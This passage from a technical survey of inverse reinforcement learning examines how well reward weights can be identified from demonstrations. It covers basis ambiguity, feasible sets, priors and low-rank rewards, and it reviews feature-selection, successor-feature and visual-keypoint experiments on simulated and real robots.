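An encoder has no reason to output minutes and close passes separately. Suppose it outputs φ₁ = minutes + close passes and φ₂ = minutes − close passes. The cost has not changed, but its weights have:

minutes + 2 × close passes = 1.5φ₁ − 0.5φ₂

Both pairs of features have the same span, and a single weight has no meaning without a fixed basis, the particular set of features used to write the costs in that span. These weights on their own therefore don't show that the driver likes φ₂ or cares three times as much about φ₁.

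After the change, the driver's exchange rate is still two minutes per close pass. One more close pass raises φ₁ by 1 and lowers φ₂ by 1, which adds 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 to the cost. One more minute raises both by 1 and adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. An analyst with a real encoder could make the same comparison using pairs of recordings that differ by one close pass or by one minute. Someone has to find and label those recordings, so training the features without labels only postpones this work.

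Common ways of choosing among weights also depend on the basis. A driver who cares only about time has weights of 1 and 0 on the original features but 0.5 and 0.5 on the mixed ones, so a method that favours zero weights treats this driver's cost function as simple only in the original basis. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* requires non-negative weights on its handwritten features. Doing the same with φ₁ and φ₂ would be a serious mistake, because no cost function with non-negative weights on these two features can treat a close pass as worse than one extra minute.

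Learned features may also duplicate each other. If two outputs of an encoder are the same on all the training data, weights of 5 and −4 fit as well as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Both pairs of weights give the same cost while the outputs are equal, but the costs may differ greatly if the outputs diverge in a situation that was not in the training data.

### More roads and more experts

The simplest remedy is to watch the driver on another road. If the driver takes the 20-minute trip on the road where the other trip takes 35 minutes, then w ≤ 2.5 and the interval shrinks to between 1 and 2.5. Someone who could choose the roads would pick one whose two trips have equal cost when w is at the midpoint of the current interval, so that each choice halves the interval. Ten such roads would reduce an interval of width 2 to about 0.002 if the driver never made a mistake. Ordinary recordings narrow the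 interval more slowly because many of the choices in them are ones any plausible driver would make.

For unrestricted rewards, Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two noisy experts can determine the reward up to a constant. The experts must share the reward but differ enough in their discount factors or in how the world responds to their actions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) starts from the same idea. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that this approach fails when one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second turn the reward into the same new reward, because neither expert's behaviour can then rule out the new reward.

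A deadline can make a second environment unnecessary. On the last step before it, only the immediate reward and a known final reward affect the expert's choice, so the action probabilities directly reveal differences in immediate reward. Earlier steps add information about the states that the expert can reach. Cao and colleagues show that this can determine an unchanging reward up to a constant, but only if the expert can reach every state in the same number of steps. The ring road fails this condition because after an even number of moves the car can be at only half of the junctions. It would meet the condition if the car could wait at a junction.

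All of these methods assume that the cost function stays the same when the setting changes. If the driver's weight differs between the two roads, there may be no single value that fits both, which is at least informative. Cao and colleagues' theorem explicitly allows for the possibility that no reward explains both experts.

#### Feasible sets from imperfect experts

The interval from 1 to 3 is a feasible set, which contains every cost consistent with the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds such sets from several imperfect experts, each with a limit on how far their behaviour may be from optimal. The method keeps only the rewards under which every expert stays within their limit.

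Suppose two drivers share the weight w = 2, but one always takes the slow trip and the other the fast one. At w = 2, the slow trip costs 2 more than the middle trip, and the fast trip costs 4 more. If the analyst knows these limits on each driver's excess cost, the slow driver's behaviour implies w ≥ 2 and the fast driver's implies w ≤ 2, so together they determine the weight exactly. An optimal driver's behaviour on the same road would only have narrowed the weight to the interval from 1 to 3. Kim and colleagues prove more generally that experts whose behaviour varies enough can make up for the absence of a good one.

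However, the result depends heavily on the limits. If the analyst allows the two drivers 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4, the interval widens to between 1.5 and 2.25. Allowing the fast driver only 3 excludes the true weight from the set. An analyst probably could not know that a driver is exactly four minutes' worth from the optimum without already knowing how many minutes a close pass is worth. A rough bound from skill ratings or past performance is more realistic, but it gives a wider set.

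Adding an expert never enlarges the feasible set, and Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the set must shrink. They also construct datasets on which their error bound becomes arbitrarily small while the error of methods based on maximum entropy or rankings stays constant. These examples prove that such failures can happen, but not how common they are. A constant reward, which makes all behaviour equally good, stays in the feasible set however many experts the analyst adds, so the analyst still needs a rule for choosing a reward from the set.

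### Prior guesses and posterior distributions

Junca and Leiva point out that when the expert is optimal, standard apprenticeship learning finds an arbitrary member of the feasible set. They propose starting from a guess at the cost and choosing the member closest to it. If the analyst guesses w = 5 for the driver of the middle trip, the method returns 3, the nearest weight in the interval. A guess of 1.5 is already in the interval, so it stays at 1.5. The demonstrations restrict the answer to the interval, and the guess determines which weight in it is chosen. For experts who may not be optimal, they add a parameter that sets how much the guess counts relative to the demonstrations.

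A learner can represent its uncertainty with a posterior distribution instead of choosing one weight. If every w from 0 to 5 is equally likely beforehand and the driver is optimal, every w from 1 to 3 is equally likely after the driver chooses the middle trip. On the new road, the short trip has an expected cost of 20 + 6 × 2 = 32, so the learner takes it, but the posterior gives a 25% chance that the driver would prefer the long one. A cautious system could ask before it acts. Bayesian REX is one method that computes such a distribution for weights on learned features.

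The 25% depends on the prior as well as the data. An analyst could just as reasonably describe the driver by 1/w, the number of close passes the driver would accept to save a minute. If all values of 1/w are equally likely, the chance that the driver prefers the long trip falls to 10%. Observing more mornings on the old road would not change either figure, because every w between 1 and 3 predicts the same choice there.

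### Few changes and few features

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) guess at the reward's structure instead of at particular weights. They study rewards that vary over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because each time step has its own free function v. Among the rewards that reproduce the expert's behaviour, they look for either the one that changes least often or the one that needs the fewest features.

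To find the reward with the fewest changes, Shehab and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the final step. It extends an interval for as long as some constant reward can explain the behaviour, and starts a new interval when none can. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. They tested it on a 5 × 5 grid with 50 time steps and five changes at random times. The algorithm found all five changes when given either the expert's exact action probabilities or 8 million demonstrations, but it found an average of 3.5 with 1 million demonstrations and only 1.1 with 200,000. The expert's policy has 1,250 combinations of position and time, each with its own action probabilities to estimate, which helps to explain why the algorithm needed so much data.

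Searching for the fewest features is closer to the problem of learned features. The rewards form a matrix with one column for each time step. If every reward is a weighted sum of the same K features, the matrix has a rank of at most K, because K columns are enough to build all the others. Minimising the rank is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute that an algorithm can optimise efficiently. The columns of the solution give both the features and the weights, so nobody has to choose the features beforehand.

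Rank is the same in every basis, so it also avoids the problem with counting non-zero weights. But it is informative only if the weights vary, because a single unchanging cost always has rank 1, with the cost itself as the only feature. Shehab and colleagues did not test it, but the same method might estimate how many desiderata a group of people shares if it used a column for each expert instead of each time step.

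In Shehab and colleagues' experiment, the true reward had two features, one for a home in the corner of the grid and one for a source of water, with weights that drifted at random. The recovered features closely matched the true ones after the researchers aligned the recovered basis with the true one and rescaled and shifted the weights. They needed this step because infinitely many pairs of features would have fitted equally well. The result is good evidence that the method can find the span of the true features, but someone who didn't already know about the home and the water would still have to work out which mixtures of the recovered features to look at.

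They also tested whether the recovered rewards work in new environments by adding walls or "sticky" cells, which are hard to leave, to the grid. The scores below are log-likelihoods of the true expert's behaviour in the new grid, so values closer to zero are better.

| Source of the policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
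| Expert's old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one in both grids. In the grid with walls, the other two IRL methods did worse than reusing the old policy, so inferring a reward does not guarantee better transfer. The maximum entropy method was at a disadvantage because it could learn only a constant reward, even though it had the true features. All the methods received the expert's exact policy in these transfer tests, but a designer with a few hundred recorded drives will know that policy far less precisely.

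### Asking people

A designer who can question the driver doesn't have to wait for a road that reveals the trade-off. Asking "Would you rather drive for 35 minutes with no close passes or 20 minutes with six?" divides the interval at w = 2.5, and the next question can divide what remains. The questions can also use learned features without naming them. If the driver watches recordings of two trips and prefers one, the answer limits the difference in their costs, and that difference is the same in every basis.

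Answers are also behaviour, so they need a model of error too. A person may choose differently when reading a description than when driving. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here because treating an answer as sincere and well informed is an assumption about the planner. They see some hope in the fact that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that people share assumptions a designer could build in.

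The analyst can also ask the expert about mistakes. On every road, the driver who notices half of the close passes looks exactly like an attentive driver with a weight of 1. If that driver recalls three close passes after a trip that had six, the analyst has a reason to double the weight.

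## Simulated control tasks with a known reward

Nobody can check a weight inferred from a person's driving against the true one, because there is no independent record of how much that person minds a close pass. In a simulator, researchers can write a reward, train a program to maximise it, and give the program's behaviour to an IRL algorithm as demonstrations, without revealing the reward. They can then measure the learner's return, which is the total true reward it collects, and compare the recovered reward with the true one.

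The return is easier to measure, but it reveals less about trade-offs. Suppose a robot's reward is the distance it covers minus a penalty for effort. A run with a distance of 5,000 and a penalty of 200 has the same return as one with a distance of 5,100 and a penalty of 300. A learner can therefore come close to the expert's return while giving effort the wrong weight, especially if the penalty is a small part of the total.

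Simulated experts are also easier to learn from than people. An expert trained by RL on a reward falls short of the optimum, but it probably doesn't share a person's habits or misperceptions. The learner usually receives a short list of exact positions and speeds instead of a camera image. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on drivers, but success doesn't show that it can handle what the simulator leaves out.

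### Choosing features from a list of polynomials

*Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) tested whether an algorithm can pick its own features from a list that a program generates. The candidates are the state variables, their squares, and the products of every pair. With d state variables there are d + d(d+1)/2 candidates, or 170 when d is 17. A learner that matches the expert's average on every candidate also matches the mean and covariance of the expert's states. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024) adds products of three variables. If the list contains every such product, it has 1,139 candidates for 17 state variables.

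That is far too many to fit to 150 demonstrations, so both methods keep only a few. They have no reward values to guide the selection, so they use a substitute called a pseudo-label. The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate how common each state is in the expert's data. The algorithm places a small bell curve on every recorded state and adds the curves up, a technique called kernel density estimation.
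2. Use these estimates to calculate the log-probability of each demonstrated trajectory. This number is the trajectory's pseudo-label.
3. Add up each candidate feature along each trajectory, and measure how well the totals predict the pseudo-labels. The measure is the F-statistic, which for one feature and N trajectories equals (N − 2)r²/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the totals and the labels.
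4. Keep the candidates with the highest F-statistics and fit their weights with the maximum entropy model. The algorithm trains a policy on the current reward, compares its feature totals with the expert's, adjusts the weights by a multiple of the difference, and repeats.

Testing each candidate on its own is fast because the work grows linearly with the number of candidates. But it can select several near-copies of the same feature and miss a feature that is useful only in combination with another.

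The earlier paper tried the method on three small tasks. In Pendulum, the learner must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. In CartPole, it balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot it swings a two-link arm above a given height. The table gives average returns, and its last column shows a published benchmark for RL with the true reward.

| Task | Selected features | All candidates | Hand-picked | State variables only | RL with true reward |
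|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −216.8 | −220.8 | −214.1 | −467.8 | −157.0 |
| CartPole | 454.9 | 114.7 | 92.9 | 8.4 | 500.0 |
| Acrobot | −134.6 | −132.3 | −500.0 | −500.0 | −73.5 |

On CartPole, using every candidate feature was much worse than using a selection. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise and chance correlations caused this, which fits with the fact that each extra feature gives the learner another average to estimate and match. On the other two tasks, selection made little difference to the return, although it brought the distribution of the learner's states closer to the expert's. The hand-picked features failed on two of the three tasks despite repeated attempts to improve them.

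Two of these tasks, CartPole and Acrobot, involve no trade-off. The true reward in CartPole is 1 for every step on which the pole is upright, and in Acrobot it is −1 for every step until the arm reaches its target. Only the Pendulum reward combines several concerns, by penalising the squares of the angle, the angular velocity and the torque. CartPole and Acrobot can therefore test whether a few polynomials can substitute for a goal, but not whether trade-off weights can be recovered.

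### From probable trajectories to rewarding ones

Using log-probabilities as labels seems natural under the maximum entropy model, where a trajectory's log-probability is its total reward minus a constant. Any feature that helps predict the log-probability should then be part of the reward.

However, the density estimate measures how typical a trajectory's states are in the expert's data, and preferences are only one reason a state may be typical. The starting states in these experiments are random, so a trajectory with an unusual start receives a low label even if the expert handles it perfectly. Physics also makes some states typical, since a hopping robot spends time falling whatever its reward is.

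The earlier paper makes a further simplification by multiplying the probabilities of the individual states, as if each were independent of the one before. Consider a commuter who spends more recorded time at one red light than anywhere else. Under this formula, the most probable trip of a given length consists entirely of waiting at that light. The later paper instead estimates the density of pairs of successive states:

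log P(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σₜ [log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)]

A trip now scores well only if its transitions are common. An impossible jump between two common places would not score highly, but the commuter's wait still would, because staying put is common at a red light. The transition probabilities still reflect both the expert's choices and the physics of the environment.

Baimukashev and colleagues also add poor trajectories to the data before they select features, and give each one a random label from the lowest tenth of the expert's range. These trajectories come from an RL agent trained for only 40,000 steps. They do not name the reward they used for this training, but it was probably the true one, which somebody with only demonstrations would not have. Even if it was not, labelling the trajectories as improbable gives the algorithm the information that clumsy movement is bad. The selection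 is unsupervised only in the sense that it uses no reward values.

These problems affect which features the algorithm selects, not how it weights them. The last step runs the learner in the simulator and compares its feature totals with the expert's, so a poor selection should lead to poor behaviour. The returns are therefore a useful test of the selection, regardless of the theory behind it.

### Returns and recovered rewards

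The later paper uses four simulated robots: the two-dimensional runner HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d, the one-legged Hopper, and the many-legged Ant. All four run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that RL researchers often use. The expert, an RL agent trained on the true reward, supplied 100 trajectories for Hopper and 150 for each of the other tasks.

The baselines were generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Both train a neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and reward the learner for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

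| Task | Selected features | GAIL | AIRL | Expert | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,514 | 2,186 | 5,264 | 6,806 | 12 |
| Walker2d | 3,108 | 872 | 1,856 | 4,242 | 16 |
| Hopper | 2,110 | 628 | 1,289 | 2,901 | 10 |
| Ant | 2,236 | −389 | −1,189 | 1,970 | 20 |

The learner reached 81% of the expert's return on HalfCheetah and 73% on both Walker2d and Hopper. Its average on Ant was higher than the expert's, but both averages have standard deviations of nearly 1,000, so this is not evidence that it was better. Random subsets of the candidates scored −213 on HalfCheetah and −777 on Ant, while using only the state variables, without any products, scored 4,923 and 1,681. The selection step therefore helps, though on HalfCheetah a weighted sum of the state variables already achieved most of the return.

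Baimukashev and colleagues compare their 10 to 20 weights with the 609 parameters in the adversarial methods' reward network, and argue that the smaller model needs less data. A network with 17 inputs and one hidden layer of 32 units has 609 parameters. The same design would have 417 for Hopper's 11 state variables and 929 for Ant's 27, so 609 may not be right for every task. The adversarial network is much larger either way, but its size may not explain the difference in returns. The methods also differ in how they train, and the negative returns of both rivals on Ant suggest that those runs failed outright. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

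A short reward has the advantage that people can read it. For HalfCheetah, the algorithm recovered

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈ + (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆ − 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

Here s₈ is the robot's forward speed, and each variable is rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward is the distance moved forward minus a penalty for high torque. The largest weight, 1.59, is on forward speed, so the algorithm found the expert's main goal.

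However, the weight it found on speed varies with s₁₁. When the other variables in the first bracket are at their averages, the weight is 1.59 + 0.57 = 2.16 if s₁₁ is one standard deviation above its average and 1.02 if it is one standard deviation below. The true reward has no such interaction. It also has no terms like −1.24s₉², which may describe how this expert happens to run rather than what it was trying to achieve.

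The trade-off between speed and effort is even harder to find in the formula. Torque is not among the state variables, so no candidate feature measures it directly. Baimukashev and colleagues consider the negative coefficients on s₂ and s₁₆ consistent with the torque penalty. But the s₁₆ term, −0.06s₁₆s₈, becomes a bonus whenever s₁₆ is below its average and the robot is moving forward faster than average. An effort penalty should penalize strong pushes in either direction. The experiment therefore recovers the expert's main objective but gives little evidence about the weight of the effort penalty.

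To check the reward as a whole, the paper compares the total recovered reward with the total true reward on 150 HalfCheetah trajectories from the expert's own data. The correlation was 0.78, so a straight-line fit would account for about 61% of the variation. This is a good result for an algorithm that received no reward values, and it shows that the recovered reward can partly distinguish the expert's better runs from its worse ones. The comparison doesn't test how the recovered reward would score a fall, or a way of running that the expert never used. The paper also doesn't compare the recovered reward with a reward for speed alone, which might have done equally well.

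The researchers also changed the reward to see whether the robot's behaviour would change accordingly. Doubling the weight on forward speed raised its average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving the weight lowered it to 0.09. Both changes were in the right direction, but speed varied within each condition by about as much as its average. A more demanding test would double the weight on distance in the true reward, train a new expert, and check whether its speed changed by the same amount, as it should if the recovered trade-off is right.

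### Benchmark rewards are already short sums

Researchers gave the experts in these experiments few desiderata. All four MuJoCo rewards combine forward distance with a penalty on torque. Explaining such an expert with a dozen features shows that an algorithm can find a reward with few terms where one exists, but it provides no evidence that a driver's cost has equally few.

The tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots, have similar rewards, each designed by a person around two or three ideas. According to Touati and colleagues, the reward for a walker's standing task combines an upright torso with a minimum height. The rewards for walking and running add forward speed, and the reward for flipping includes angular momentum instead.

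These tasks are not trivial for a linear model, though, because they test whether learned features can express simple nonlinear rewards. The reward for making the suite's cheetah walk rises in proportion to its forward speed up to 2 metres per second, then stops rising. For running, the limit is 10 metres per second. A weighted sum that contains only speed would always favour going faster, so it could represent neither limit. The features must include something that levels off at the right speed, and learned features may or may not include it.

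Researchers could make the test more informative by varying the number of terms in the true reward. They might start with two desiderata, then add thresholds, exceptions and interactions, and record how many learned features each version requires. They could also train several experts with the same desiderata but different weights. Baimukashev and colleagues expect that one set of features might describe such a group, with only the weights differing between experts, but they used one expert per task in their experiments.

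### Learning features while imitating

Somebody still has to choose which polynomials to use. Successor Feature Matching (SFM) instead trains an encoder while the learner practises. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) wanted to match an expert's features without the discriminator used in GAIL and AIRL, because training the learner and the discriminator against each other is often unstable.

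The algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. Run the current policy and store the transitions.
2. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by passing the demonstrated states through the encoder.
3. Train a second network to predict the learner's own successor features.
4. Subtract the learner's feature expectations from the expert's, and use the difference as the reward weights w.
5. Change the policy a little so that its actions lead to higher values of w·ψ, where ψ are the predicted successor features.
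6. Update the encoder with one of the unsupervised losses, such as reconstruction or forward prediction.

As in Ho and colleagues' method, the weights reflect the learner's current mistakes and become zero when it matches the expert. SFM adds a learned encoder and successor features, which remove the need to learn a new prediction of the return each time w changes.

Step 4 needs the learner's feature expectations from the start of an episode. Averaging complete runs would give a very noisy estimate when γ is close to 1. Jain and colleagues avoid this by averaging ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′) over stored transitions, where a and a′ are actions that the current policy would take. In the discounted sum of these differences along a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, as in potential shaping, and only the starting value remains. This lets the algorithm reuse transitions from older policies.

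Since the encoder receives only states, the algorithm does not need the expert's actions. It could in principle learn from a video of someone driving, without a record of the pedals or the steering wheel. The experiments did not test this, because the states were joint positions and velocities rather than images.

#### Results from one demonstration

The tests covered ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: two for a cheetah, four for a quadruped and four for a two-legged walker. In each, the learner received one 1,000-step demonstration from an RL agent trained on the true reward. The demonstration did not include the agent's actions. The learner then practised for a million steps without receiving any reward. Jain and colleagues repeated each test with ten random seeds.

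In the reported results, SFM outperformed its competitors by 16% on mean normalised return, which uses a random policy and the expert as reference points. Without normalisation, SFM's return averages 810 across the ten tasks. GAIfO, an adversarial method that also learns from states alone, is next best at 676. Behavioural cloning averages 139 even though it received the expert's actions, probably because its errors compounded.

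SFM had the highest return on six of the ten tasks. On the quadruped's running task it scored 672, while the next best method scored 434. On the cheetah's running task it scored 649, below three adversarial methods that scored between 748 and 782. Jain and his colleagues wrote their own versions of two of those three methods, including GAIfO.

SFM was also less sensitive than GAIfO to the choice of RL algorithm. With an older, weaker algorithm, SFM's average fell from 810 to 793, while GAIfO's fell from 676 to 562. This supports the claim that direct feature matching is easier to train than an adversarial game.

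#### Which unsupervised loss worked

The ten tasks also provide a comparison of encoders. The table gives average returns for each robot, calculated from the results for individual tasks.

| Features | Cheetah | Quadruped | Walker | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, no training | 654 | 605 | 452 | 553 |
| Reconstruction | 762 | 639 | 747 | 707 |
| Distance in time (HILP) | 681 | 210 | 786 | 534 |
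| Inverse dynamics | 765 | 155 | 850 | 555 |
| Forward prediction | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |
| Adversarial | 593 | 781 | 750 | 731 |

Forward prediction was the only loss that worked well on all three robots. Inverse dynamics was slightly better than forward prediction on the walker but nearly useless on the quadruped, where an untrained network did far better. Jain and colleagues think that inverse dynamics is hard to learn for the quadruped, and that distances in time are hard to learn while the policy keeps changing, because the data changes with it.

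SFM's headline gain over its rivals was measured with the forward-prediction encoder, which had the best returns on the same ten tasks. With reconstruction, SFM would have averaged 707, still above GAIfO's 676, but with inverse dynamics, HILP or random features it would have averaged well below 676. Someone with only demonstrations has no true returns to use in choosing among these losses. Forward prediction performed consistently, so it is a sensible first choice for similar robots, but another loss could work better in a different environment.

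#### Whether the reward is in the span

The matching guarantee assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generally ensure this without privileged information. They propose that features which distinguish many kinds of behaviour will be rich enough to represent the reward this way, and they believe their results validate this.

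The results support the weaker conclusion that matching these features was usually enough to obtain a high return. A learner can obtain a high return this way even when the reward is outside the features' span. In the CartPole experiment, the true reward is 1 if the pole is upright and 0 otherwise, and no quadratic function has that shape. Matching a selection of quadratic features still gave a return of 455 out of 500, because a learner whose pole angle and speed vary as little as the expert's will keep the pole up. Similarly, 128 learned features may constrain a robot's movements so tightly that it must run like the expert, whatever the expert's reward is.

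A high return may require little of the features. On the quadruped's standing task, SFM scored 914 with features from an untrained random network and 942 with features trained by forward prediction. The reward may be close to the span of 128 random features, or standing still may be easy to copy.

The researchers had the true rewards, so they could have tested the assumption directly by freezing the trained encoder, fitting the true reward to its 128 features by linear regression on new states, and reporting the error. A small error would show that the reward is nearly in the span of those features. A large error together with a high return would show that the learner had succeeded by copying the expert's movements closely. Neither result would show whether the demonstration determines the weights, which SFM does not try to recover.

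### Features learned before any task exists

In SFM, the encoder trains on data from a learner that is already trying to imitate one expert. Testing the hypothesis that a few features serve many experts requires a harder test, in which the features are learned before the rewards are specified. Touati and colleagues ran such a test in 2023. Their comparison is old for this field, but it applied the same procedure to an unusually wide range of losses.

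The researchers trained ten kinds of features, plus forward-backward representations, on transitions collected by three exploration algorithms and stored without rewards. Each method learned 50 features for a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped, and 100 for a maze. The researchers then revealed 13 tasks: four for each robot, and one in the maze with 20 different goals to reach. For the robots, they fitted weights to 10,000 samples of the true reward. For the maze, they computed the weights from the known position of the goal. They then ran the policy for those weights without further training.

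The reference for each task was a separate RL agent trained on the same recorded data with the true rewards added. Forward-backward representations reached 81% of this agent's performance on average, and Laplacian features reached 74%. These were the only two methods that performed consistently well across tasks and datasets.

The other methods often did well on one robot and failed on another. Averaged over the three datasets, Laplacian features scored 570 in the maze, while reconstruction scored 5 and inverse dynamics 6, which fits the earlier point that preserving the agent's position is not enough. Inverse dynamics scored well on the cheetah but not on the quadruped. With one dataset, it scored 248 for making the quadruped stand, while random features scored 966. The same weakness appeared later in SFM's experiments, so it is less likely to be an accident of either set-up.

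Forward prediction, the best loss in SFM, also failed in the maze, with a score of about 10. SFM's ten tasks did not include a maze, so its good results with forward prediction may not extend to tasks where an agent must reach one particular place.

The training data mattered as much as the loss in some cases. Contrastive features scored 736 in the maze with one dataset, but only 12 and 19 with the other two. A developer who wants to learn drivers' costs therefore has reason to check features on more than one collection of recordings before freezing the encoder.

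#### How many directions the features use

Touati and colleagues also counted the independent directions in which the 50 or 100 features varied by more than a small threshold. In the maze, random features and those from reconstruction, inverse dynamics and the two forms of forward prediction varied in at most about 38% of the available directions. Features from the methods that succeeded there varied in all of them.

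The quadruped results were different. With one of the datasets, forward prediction used only 15% of its 50 directions, yet it scored highest of all the methods on three of the four quadruped tasks. Inverse dynamics used twice as many directions and scored lowest on all four. On this robot, which information the features kept mattered more than how many directions they used.

This is some of the most direct evidence from simulation that a few learned features can serve several rewards, but it has two weaknesses. The regression can magnify directions that vary too little to pass the threshold, so more than eight features may have contributed. The rewards for the four tasks (jumping, running, standing and walking) also share terms.

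#### What the 81% measures

A method can fall short because the reward is outside the span of the features, or because the networks that predict the long-term feature totals and choose the actions are inaccurate, so the 81% does not measure how well the features represent the rewards. Touati and colleagues report that the feature losses were easy to fit and that the difficult part was learning those predictions and policies. They tested only deterministic environments and caution that conclusions may differ for random ones.

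The average also depends on the agent used for comparison. With one dataset, the agents trained on the true reward did poorly on every quadruped task. Dividing by their low scores made some zero-shot methods, especially forward prediction, look better than they were.

A more important difference from IRL is that the algorithm received samples of the reward. With 10,000 samples and 50 features, regression determines the weights easily, so the experiment does not test whether behaviour reveals them. Features that fail under these conditions will also fail to recover the reward from demonstrations alone, but success does not show that the weights can be identified from an expert's choices.

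#### Imitation with a pre-trained model

A behaviour foundation model could use demonstrations instead of reward samples. The model already has a policy and predicted feature totals for each weight vector z, so an algorithm can search for the 50 numbers in z that bring those totals closest to a demonstration's, instead of training a policy. Jain and colleagues cite *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, by Pirotta and co-workers (2024), as an example of pre-training with successor features that allows rapid imitation. They contrast it with SFM, which doesn't need a large and diverse dataset but has to practise again for each expert.

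The z that gives the best imitation need not be the expert's own, as with the weights of 1.67 and 2 on close passes. If no policy in the model's family behaves like the expert, the algorithm will return the closest one but won't recover a meaningful trade-off.

Cetin and colleagues dropped the fixed weighted sum by using auto-regressive features and saw only moderate gains. This is roughly what one would expect when researchers write the benchmark rewards as combinations of a few terms.

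### Changing the robot or the floor

Baimukashev and colleagues, citing earlier work on adversarial IRL, say their rewards are robust to changes in dynamics because the rewards depend only on the state. They tested their policies from new starting states but did not report tests with a heavier robot or a more slippery floor.

The recovered HalfCheetah reward may not transfer well to a new floor. A term like −1.24s₉² may fit the way the expert ran on the original floor. On ice, the best gait under the true reward might be different, and this term could penalise it, whereas the true reward for distance would not. A robot with the recovered reward can at least train again on the new floor, but it might learn to keep the old gait even if that makes it slower.

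A pre-trained model's predictions of future features also depend on how the robot moves. If one leg becomes heavier, the predictions will be wrong even if the weights are exactly right, and the model will need new data before it can choose good actions. The low-rank rewards recovered by Shehab and colleagues, however, transferred well between small grids. To run a similar test on a robot, researchers could change the floor, train one agent on the recovered reward and another on the true reward, and compare their true returns. Both agents would have adapted to the new floor, so any loss would come from errors in the recovered reward.

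## Experiments on camera and game images

For the HalfCheetah robot, forward speed was one of the 17 numbers in the state, so the algorithm only had to select and weight that number. A camera image contains no such number. Programs that learn Atari video games often receive four successive greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values, none of which is the speed of a car or the distance to an enemy. An encoder has to compute these quantities from groups of pixels that move around the screen.

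Most of an image is also irrelevant to the task, but irrelevant parts may still correlate with the expert's success. For example, if a driver's most careful trips all took place in the morning, the angle of the sunlight would correlate with careful driving. With a dozen demonstrations and thousands of pixels, some patterns will fit the expert's behaviour by chance.

### Finding a cup

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, taught a PR2 robot two household tasks. People gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. The paper directly compares a neural cost with a simpler one on features learned without labels. It was an early attempt to learn a neural cost on a real robot and is now mainly of historical interest.

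In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack. It succeeded every time, but the cost received only the gripper's position and velocity relative to the slot, so this result is not evidence about visual features.

The other task was to pour almonds into a cup whose position varied. The robot's state did not include this position, so the robot had to find the cup by camera. Finn and colleagues trained an autoencoder without labels on 3,000 images from the demonstrations and used it to reduce each image to two points. The cost function's inputs were the coordinates and velocities of these two points and of three points on the gripper, 26 numbers in all.

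On average, 84.7% of the almonds ended up in the cup with a neural cost, while none did with the simpler cost, which the paper calls affine. The affine cost takes weighted sums of the 26 inputs, squares them and adds the results. Finn and colleagues point out that such a cost is linear in the squares and products of the inputs. These terms are much like the polynomial features that Baimukashev and colleagues used for simulated robots.

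The quadratic cost may have failed because the robot must hold its own cup upright until it reaches the target and then tip it. Under a quadratic cost, the best position for the gripper can only change in proportion to the distance from the target, so the cost cannot represent a sudden switch from upright to tipped. The neural cost could represent this switch because it computed 100 further features from the same 26 numbers, which it learned to do from the demonstrations. The unlabelled visual features evidently contained enough information to find the target cup, but the expert's cost was probably not a weighted sum of their squares and products.

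When the robot reused a finished neural cost to learn to pour into a cup in a new position, it succeeded only 34% of the time. The 84.7% success rate came from runs in which the algorithm kept adjusting the cost while the robot practised with the new position. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex movements their learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally. They also tried to learn a cost directly from pixels, but report that this failed because the problem was too underdetermined.

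### Weights on keypoints

Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, kept the weighted sum. Their encoder is an autoencoder trained to rebuild each image from four points on it, called keypoints, which tend to settle where the images vary most. They trained it on 108 short videos of a robot arm holding an object. Nobody labelled the object, but the researchers partly made up for the missing labels by moving only the arm's last joint in each video, so that the keypoints would settle on the object instead of the arm.

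The cost adds up each keypoint's squared distance from its position in the goal image:

c = Σₖ [aₖ(xₖ − xₖ\*)² + bₖ(yₖ − yₖ\*)²]

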